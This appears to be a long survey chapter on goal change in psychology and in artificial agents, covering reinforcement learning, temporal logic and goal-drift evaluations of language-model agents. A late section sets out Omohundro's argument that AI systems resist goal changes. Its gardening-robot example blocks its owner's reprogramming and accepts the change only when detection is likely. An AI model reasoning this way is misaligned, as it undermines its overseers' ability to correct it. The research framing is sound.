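Accommodation can mean lowering a goal, turning to a new one, or caring less about a goal whose level has not changed. A model with only a reference value and an error does not represent this last change. In questionnaires, people rated goals as less important when they felt further from reaching them, and changes over time followed the same pattern. Brandtstädter and Rothermund interpret this as people playing down goals they cannot reach. It could also mean that people make less progress on goals they care less about. The link was weaker or absent among people with more symptoms of depression. If depression involves difficulty letting go of goals, this fits the first explanation better, but the evidence is still correlational.

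Brandtstädter and Rothermund argue that people cannot let go of a goal simply by deciding to. Someone who resolves to give up a blocked goal has already begun to value it less, so the decision results from the change rather than causing it. This resembles Powers's view that people's goals can reorganise without their knowing why.

Experiments with impossible tasks suggest that people can stop working on a goal without disengaging from it mentally. Ntoumanis and Sedikides review studies of people pursuing a goal they could not reach in *Holding on (to the Goal) or Letting it Go and Move On?*. Those who pursued it for enjoyment or personal benefit found it hard to disengage mentally, even after they had stopped trying. If they realised early that the goal was out of reach, they were more likely to take up an alternative. Early realisation did not have this effect on people who acted out of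 guilt or pressure.

In feedback terms, a person may keep comparing the present state with the reference after they have stopped acting on the difference. An observer who disturbed the variable would see no resistance and might conclude that the person no longer had the goal, even though they still cared about it.

People can also spend months undecided about a goal, which psychologists call an *action crisis*. Among 58 students, those who were more torn about their goals at the start of a semester were less satisfied with their lives at the end, even after accounting for their initial satisfaction. Marathon runners in the same state produced more of the stress hormone cortisol and ran worse in a race two weeks later. A single loop cannot model this indecision, but the conflict between two higher loops that Powers and his colleagues described in 1960 might.

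In *Goal Representation and Reflection*, Cheung (2025) asked people to rate their goals over three months on six qualities, including how valuable, attainable and measurable they were. The ratings differed in how stable they were and in how well they predicted effort, progress and action crises. In a separate study, people valued goals more when they connected them with more of their identities. This fits the idea that lower goals serve higher ones, but Cheung asked about goals and identities at the same time, so the study cannot show which came first.

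### Speed of progress

Carver and Scheier's rate loop implies that people's feelings should depend on how fast they are progressing, not how far they have left to go. In one of the first tests, Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, asked people which of two imagined outcomes would satisfy them more. People preferred rising from the 30th to the 70th percentile of a class in three weeks to making the same rise in six. They even preferred small, fast improvements to larger, slower ones. But people may be poor judges of how they would feel, and they may have preferred faster rises because they expected further improvement.

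Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002) controlled the feedback people received on an ambiguous task and measured their actual moods. In the last block, everyone was told that they had got half the answers right. Some had improved to that level, some had declined to it and others had started and finished there. Compared with this third group, those who had improved reported better moods and those who had declined reported worse ones. All three groups finished equally far from a perfect score, so that distance cannot explain the difference. However, participants did not know that the task was over, and those who were improving had more reason to expect a good next block.

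Phan and Beck point out that earlier work mostly studied people who were unsure of reaching their goals. For them, fast progress might be pleasant only because it makes success more likely. Beck, Scholer and Hughes (2017), in *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences*, addressed part of this problem in two experiments with 62 and 134 people, who did simulated office work to earn five dollars. Partway through, some lost part of their progress, while others began to progress more slowly. Both setbacks had the same effect on the chance of earning the money.

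An invented example shows how this is possible. Someone who processes two forms a minute has done 50 after 25 minutes. If ten forms then disappear, or the speed instead drops to 1.6 forms a minute, the total after another 25 minutes will be 90.

Both setbacks made people less enthusiastic and more frustrated, but the slower speed affected them for longer. This supports Carver and Scheier, although a simpler explanation is that losing the forms is a single annoyance that soon passes, whereas slow work keeps annoying people for as long as it lasts.

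Hsee and Abelson proposed that speed affects satisfaction in addition to the outcome itself and the change from an earlier level. A later questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, found that the weight people gave to speed depended on the situation, so the studies do not establish that speed always matters more than distance. Speed had more weight when the description emphasised change, when people controlled the outcome themselves, and when they did something for immediate satisfaction rather than as a means to something else. The last result is hard to reconcile with the view that progress matters only on the way to a result. But speed here meant how fast an outcome improved, so the finding does not apply to the couple who mastered the waltz years ago and are no longer improving.

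Outside the laboratory, *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2016) used repeated reports of mood and progress in two studies of two weeks each. It tested whether people feel better when they are being outgoing partly because they feel they are making progress, and worse when they are anxious partly because they feel they are not. The reports supported the links between these states, progress and mood, but a good mood may also make progress seem faster.

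The evidence on effort is more mixed than the evidence on feelings. Carver and Scheier expect people who feel good to ease off and people who feel bad to try harder. In Lin and colleagues' arithmetic task, people who enjoyed one block more did slightly worse in the next, by about 0.09 of an answer for each extra point of enjoyment on a seven-point scale. Among the medical students, enjoyment predicted better performance. In Beck and colleagues' second experiment, enthusiastic people also worked harder and did better, while frustrated people did worse. The results may differ because people ease off when a task matters little to them and carry on when it matters more, but the work for a five-dollar prize does not fit that pattern.

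### Attention to the process

Psychologists say a dieter has a process focus if she thinks about which foods to avoid and what to cook, and an outcome focus if she thinks about how she will look when she is thinner. In a study of overweight women, those who focused more on the process lost more weight, and those who focused more on the outcome lost less. Women who focused more on the outcome also tended to lose control after a lapse, such as by finishing a whole chocolate bar after eating one piece. The women were not randomly assigned a focus, so those who were already succeeding may have found it easier to think about cooking.

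A process focus can also make people less likely to ease off after making progress. Dieters who lost more weight in one week tended to lose less in the next, as Carver and Scheier would expect. This tendency was weaker among those who felt that they were doing the right things, rather than getting the right result. A rule such as eating no snacks after dinner still applies in a week when a dieter has lost weight, so a dieter who follows it still has a goal to work on.

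Experimenters have also told people to focus on the process, the outcome, or both. Pham and Taylor (1999) asked students preparing for an exam to imagine the steps of studying, the grade they wanted, or both. Students who imagined only the steps got better grades than those who imagined only the grade, and those who imagined both did best. Zimmerman and Kitsantas (1997) taught girls to throw darts and found that concentrating on technique helped them learn. However, girls who switched to concentrating on their scores once their technique was automatic did better than those who concentrated on technique throughout.

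Jackman and colleagues, writing about distance runners, cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Williamson and colleagues as evidence that setting goals can improve performance in sport. Williamson and colleagues found larger benefits from process goals, in the narrow sense of goals about technique, than from goals about winning. They measured the benefit by how well athletes performed, so the finding does not necessarily support the critics of endpoint goals. A swimmer may work on her stroke only because she wants to win, in which case she would presumably change it if she found a faster technique.

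Fishbach and Choi (2012) come closer to the critics' concern. They asked some people to think about why they were doing an activity, such as yoga, and others to think about the experience of doing it. Thinking about the reasons made people intend to do more, but they persisted for less time than those who thought about the experience. So thinking about the result does not always help people persist. Even so, someone who does yoga to help her bad back may last longer by attending to the stretch, and helping her back can still be her goal while she does.

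A feedback model with a changing reference value can describe much of how people revise their goals, once it allows for deadlines, fixed totals and confidence. But Lin and colleagues' equations would predict a medical student's next goal equally well whether she found the practice questions fascinating or only wanted to pass. To find out whether students value the questions for their own sake, researchers would have to offer a shortcut. For example, they could tell some students that they had already passed and see who kept answering.

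## Artificial agents whose objectives shift

Engineers can often look up an artificial agent's objective because somebody wrote it down, whereas psychologists have to ask a student what her goal is. Formal models of agents therefore make it easier to see what it takes to represent a goal that changes or has no endpoint.

### Target configurations

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad range of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of *target configurations*, even after a disturbance. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess, because it still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. A team of builders is another, because they rebuild a wall if someone removes it overnight. Billiard balls in motion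 are not an optimising system, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

This definition doesn't require a comparator, so it includes the marble in the bowl that Nagel tried to exclude. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley withstands only a few kinds of disturbance, whereas a robot built to get the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier. The robot is also more *retargetable*, because changing a few of its memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead. No tiny change to the ball and valley would do that.

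Maintenance goals fit the definition well. A heated house moves from a wide range of temperatures into a narrow one and stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but Flint excludes it because spilled water does not return.

Open-ended activity is harder to fit into Flint's account of optimisation. Flint says a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because a nudge permanently changes its orbit. But Flint later uses the satellite to illustrate a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, all of them in the target set. The first claim is more accurate, because a system with a stable limit cycle returns to it after a small disturbance, and the satellite does not. A couple who stumble and then resume their waltz are a better example of a limit cycle.

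Even so, a set of configurations can leave out what matters about a process. Suppose a lighthouse lamp should be on and off in alternate seconds. It has only two configurations and should pass through both, so the target set is as large as the basin, and a lamp stuck on would count as on target. We can fix this by making each configuration a record of the lamp's last two seconds. Of the four possible configurations, only on-off and off-on are targets, so a stuck lamp is off target. Flint's definition can therefore cover a process if each configuration includes enough of the past.

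Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit, so someone working to make money moves along a gradient and never arrives at a fixed point. In a discussion below Flint's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that a related case would require a continuous measure of goodness instead of a target set. Heylighen and Joslyn made the same change when they described goals as gradients.

The definition also requires the target set to stay the same. If the builders switch from a house to a boat on Tuesday, they are not an optimising system for either over the whole week. Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition because every system eventually runs down. With a time limit, we could also say that the builders were optimising for a house until Tuesday, but we could not tell whether they had changed their goal or just failed to build a house.

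### Goals about whole histories

Another approach is to judge an agent's whole history instead of the configuration it reaches. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language first used to specify how computer systems should behave, expresses conditions on that history with operators such as F for "eventually", G for "always" and X for "at the next step". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses this logic to express the first three examples in the table, which are standard control problems.

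| Formula | Meaning | Example | What a finite record can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| F A | Eventually A | A car reaches its goal | Success but not failure |
| G A | Always A | A pole stays upright | Failure but not success |
| F G A | Eventually always A | A pendulum swings up and stays up | Neither |
| G F A | Again and again A | A guard keeps returning to a gate | Neither |

"Eventually A" is an endpoint goal and "always A" is a maintenance goal. "Again and again A" has no endpoint either, but it allows A to be false most of the time. For example, if a guard must keep returning to a place, no visit completes the goal, and no absence proves failure as long as the guard might still return. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that adding or deleting any finite stretch at the start of a history doesn't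 change whether it meets a goal of this type.

The operator X can express a process. The lighthouse lamp's goal is G(on → X off) together with G(off → X on). Whenever the lamp is on, it must be off a second later, and whenever it is off, it must be on a second later. The order of steps in a waltz can be written the same way. This answers a critic who accepts maintenance goals but denies that a process can be a goal, at least if the objection is that a process can't serve as a standard of success.

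Yang and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what an agent can be sure of learning. Imagine a room with two buttons. One occasionally opens the door to a place the agent must reach, the other occasionally opens a trapdoor from which there is no way back, and usually neither does anything. The agent can start again as often as it likes while it is learning. If a button works with probability p, the chance that N presses reveal anything is at most:

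1 − (1 − p)^N

If each press has a probability p of one in a thousand of revealing which button is which, a thousand presses have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. If p is one in a hundred thousand, the chance is 1 per cent. An agent that does not know p therefore cannot know how many presses are enough. Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every goal in this logic that no fixed number of steps can settle. One such goal is "eventually A", which has an endpoint but no deadline, so the difficulty comes from the lack of a deadline.

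### Reward without an endpoint

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns more reward. Some tasks, such as games, are split into episodes, and the environment resets after each one. Others, such as managing a warehouse's stock, continue indefinitely.

Adding up rewards forever can give an infinite total, so designers usually either *discount* later rewards or use the long-run average reward per step. Discounting multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step then has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) and an average of 1.

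How future rewards are weighted can determine whether an agent continues an activity. Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step forever, or sell its tools now for 15 and earn nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, working is worth 10, so the robot should sell. Raising γ to 0.95 makes working worth 20, so it should keep working. It should also keep working if the aim is to maximise long-run average reward per step, because that average is 1 for working and 0 for selling.

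Long-run averages also have a weakness, because no finite period affects them. A robot that idles for its first million steps can have the same average as one that starts at once. Kazemi and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to keep returning to A but earns a reward of 1 per step only at B. If each round has k rewarded steps and two unrewarded ones, the average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.98 for k = 98. The agent can bring its long-run average up to 1 by making each stay at B longer than the last. It would still visit A infinitely often, and so satisfy both objectives, but its visits would become ever rarer. A process goal therefore often needs to specify a rate or pattern of repetition as well.

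A reward may also need to depend on what the agent has already done. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives round the same loop forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for driving that loop. A car that drives the same loop but never visits the station has the same average, so no reward that depends only on the present move can favour the first car. Le and colleagues therefore add a small device that records whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once. They prove that, with a finite memory of this kind, an average reward can represent any goal in temporal logic, whereas discounted reward in general cannot.

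An agent cannot always learn to pursue an endless goal, even when the goal can be written down. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed the resets from five standard robot simulations and ran four learning algorithms on each for three million steps. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target that jumped to a new place every 50 steps. Two algorithms usually learned this. A third learned it but then failed badly in half its runs, and the fourth mostly did not reach the targets.

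None of the four algorithms learned to swim properly in most of their runs, although swimming is a simple repeated movement. In one run, an angle that described the swimmer's position drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the algorithm kept receiving new numbers. Wan and colleagues then reported the angle as a position within a single turn, without changing the swimmer's body or the water. Three of the algorithms improved by between 347 and 1,608 per cent. They had been processing a repeated cycle as a series of new states, much as a lamp's flashing appears to have no pattern when a description of the lamp omits its past.

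### Learning that does not stop

Researchers often expect learning to end, even in tasks without an endpoint. For instance, an agent might play many games of backgammon, become good at it, and then stop learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls this assumption a dogma and proposes treating learning as endless adaptation instead of the search for a solution. It builds on *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023), which defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. *Three Dogmas* leaves open what learning aims at if there is no solution to find.

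*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) proposes one way to judge how well an agent adapts. The measure is how much more reward the agent would have earned, from each point in its history onward, by departing from its policy in some systematic way, such as by always following one fixed policy. The agent adapts well if this shortfall, averaged over its history, approaches zero.

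Suppose a stallholder can sell either umbrellas or ice cream each day, and earns £10 for matching the weather and nothing otherwise. Over a hundred days, the weather alternates between ten wet days and ten dry ones. Selling only umbrellas or only ice cream earns £500. A stallholder who starts with the right stock but always switches a day late earns £910.

The stallholder never stops adapting, but the goal of making money stays the same. Bowling and Elelimy likewise represent an agent's goal as a fixed ranking of possible histories, while its policies keep changing. An agent can therefore keep learning forever with a constant goal, so we cannot tell whether its objective shifts just from knowing that it adapts.

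Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that Abel and colleagues never define adaptation. They propose that it combines two processes. One improves performance on a known objective. The other, *novelty search*, looks for states unlike those already visited and keeps any that pass a minimum test, such as survival. Novelty search has no fixed endpoint, and it can produce new objectives for the first process to pursue. However, its rule of trying something different stays constant. Pask's Musicolour machine had already given musicians a reason to follow the same rule.

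Like Powers and Ashby, Hamidi and Deacon trace rewards to the body's reference values, and those values to evolution. They add that a lethal limit is a constraint rather than a quantity to maximise. Suppose foraging carries a 2 per cent risk of death and an animal can tolerate only 1 per cent. If foraging brings in food and resting does not, the animal should choose between them at random, foraging half the time. An agent that maximises a single expected reward never needs to randomise like this.

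Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that agents should keep learning after deployment if a reward signal is still available. They make an exception for a checkers program that has already solved the game. They list four reasons why a fixed policy goes out of date: the agent's actions change its surroundings, the surroundings change by themselves, the agent meets situations that its training did not cover, or its goals change. They treat a changed goal as a changed reward function. The change often comes from designers or others with a stake in the system, as when regulations or a company's priorities change.

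One example from Behdin and colleagues is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it with new data every couple of hours. One update cut the number of suggestions by 21 per cent and raised the proportion that programmers accepted by 28 per cent. This is good evidence for continued learning but little evidence about changing goals. Behdin and colleagues rate the importance of each of the four reasons in three cases, and changing goals are not the main reason in any of them.

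### Accepting or resisting a new goal

An agent might resist a designer's change to its reward function. A thermostat follows a new setting because its control loop doesn't compare the future under one setting with the future under another.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to develop certain drives, including one to protect their present goals, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. An agent that plans by scoring possible futures against its present objective will usually give a low score to a future in which it pursues something else.

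Suppose a gardening robot scores futures by how many tomatoes they contain, and its owner wants to reprogram it to grow roses. Without the change, it expects to grow 100 tomatoes. After the change, it would grow 200 roses and 5 tomatoes, for a score of 5. If blocking the change meant growing 2 fewer tomatoes, it would score 98. The roses add nothing to the score because the robot evaluates each future with its current objective, which counts only tomatoes.

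Whether an agent should resist a change to its goals depends on the alternatives. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, suggests that criminal systems might agree to adopt law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. Similarly, suppose the owner will scrap the robot if it is caught resisting, which would mean no tomatoes. If the chance of being caught is q, resistance has an expected score of 98(1 − q). This falls below 5 once q exceeds about 95 per cent, and the robot should then accept the change.

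Whether an agent resists a change to its objective depends partly on whether it can predict the change, can affect it, and plans far enough ahead to take the consequences into account. A reinforcement learner that only adjusts its policy to the rewards it receives doesn't predict or try to influence such changes, however skilled it is at its task. Resistance can also occur without planning. In a hierarchy of feedback loops, if someone lowers a salesperson's monthly target, a higher loop with an unchanged quarterly quota will raise the target again.

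The exact wording of the objective also matters. If a thermostat could plan and turn its own dial, the objective of keeping the room at 20°C would give it a reason to leave the dial at 20. If its objective were instead to keep the error small, meaning the difference between the dial setting and the room temperature, it would have a reason to turn the dial to whatever temperature the room already is. Locke's argument about removing discrepancies by lowering goals fails for an ordinary thermostat but would succeed for one with this second objective.

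People do not fit the simple planning model well. The woman who set out for Istanbul and stayed in Lyon did not defend her original goal. If she had planned strictly to reach Istanbul, and had foreseen how much she would like Lyon, she would have avoided the city.

### Changed goal or constant goal

If nobody wrote an agent's objective down, an observer has to infer it from behaviour, and a change in behaviour has at least two explanations. Suppose an automatic heating controller leaves this record:

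| Day | Electricity price per unit | Temperature held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10p | 20°C |
| 2 | 10p | 20°C |
| 3 | 30p | 17°C |
| 4 | 30p | 17°C |

Perhaps someone lowered the reference value on day 3. But perhaps the controller has had a single objective all along, which is to choose the temperature T that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(21.5 − T)² + 0.3 × price × T

The first part of the objective penalises departures from a comfortable 21.5°C, and the second penalises expense. The best temperature is 21.5 − 0.15 × price in pence, which is 20°C at 10p and 17°C at 30p. This constant objective fits the record exactly.

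The two explanations make different predictions for other prices. If the price drops back to 10p, a controller with a lowered reference value will stay at 17°C, while one that balances comfort and cost will return to 20°C. At 20p, the balancing controller should choose 18.5°C. Varying the price at random is therefore a good way to tell the two apart, but the four-day record alone does not provide one.

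*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a chosen frame of reference. Whether a system's goal has changed similarly depends on how the goal is defined. When a higher objective lowers a controller's reference value for room temperature, the controller's goal has changed if it is defined as a particular temperature, but not if it is defined as a balance between comfort and cost.

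If an objective may depend on the date, any change of goal can be described as part of a single constant goal. This is the reverse of the earlier problem, in which we could describe a leaf in the wind as having a goal that changed at every step. For example, an objective that rewards 20°C on days 1 and 2 and 17°C from day 3 onwards never changes, but it would fit the behaviour just as well if someone had turned the dial on a whim. To avoid fitting an objective to any change in this way, an observer has to decide beforehand what the objective may depend on, and then test it in circumstances that were not used to choose it.

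### Goal drift in language models

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving an agent a goal and seeing whether it keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) did this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using language models acting as traders in a simulated stock market. Each agent received its goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. It then either faced pressure towards a competing goal or had to pursue another goal for a time as a means to its own.

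Arike and colleagues define goal drift as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline under these conditions. The baseline matters because an agent may be bad at its task from the start. In an invented example, an agent told to invest in clean energy puts 90 per cent of its money there under neutral conditions, but only 60 per cent after a period of having to raise cash. It is now 40 percentage points short of full investment, but its drift is only 30 points because it was already 10 points short under neutral conditions.

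The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. But every agent drifted somewhat, and some drifted much more than others. Drift was stronger when the task required adapting over a long period and when the agents were under adversarial pressure. These models are several generations old, so the amounts of drift may not apply to current ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, also argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

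The agents may have drifted without adopting a new goal. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents became more prone to matching patterns in their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew longer. An agent that has made fifty trades for profit may make a fifty-first because it resembles the others. The original goal remains in the system prompt, just as the stated goal remains in place in Barlas and Yasarcan's simulated company.

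Disturbing the suspected goal, as in the test for a controlled variable, could help to distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could change the market so that the familiar trades lost money and other trades made a profit. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal should switch to the new trades, whereas one that was only continuing a pattern should keep making the old ones.
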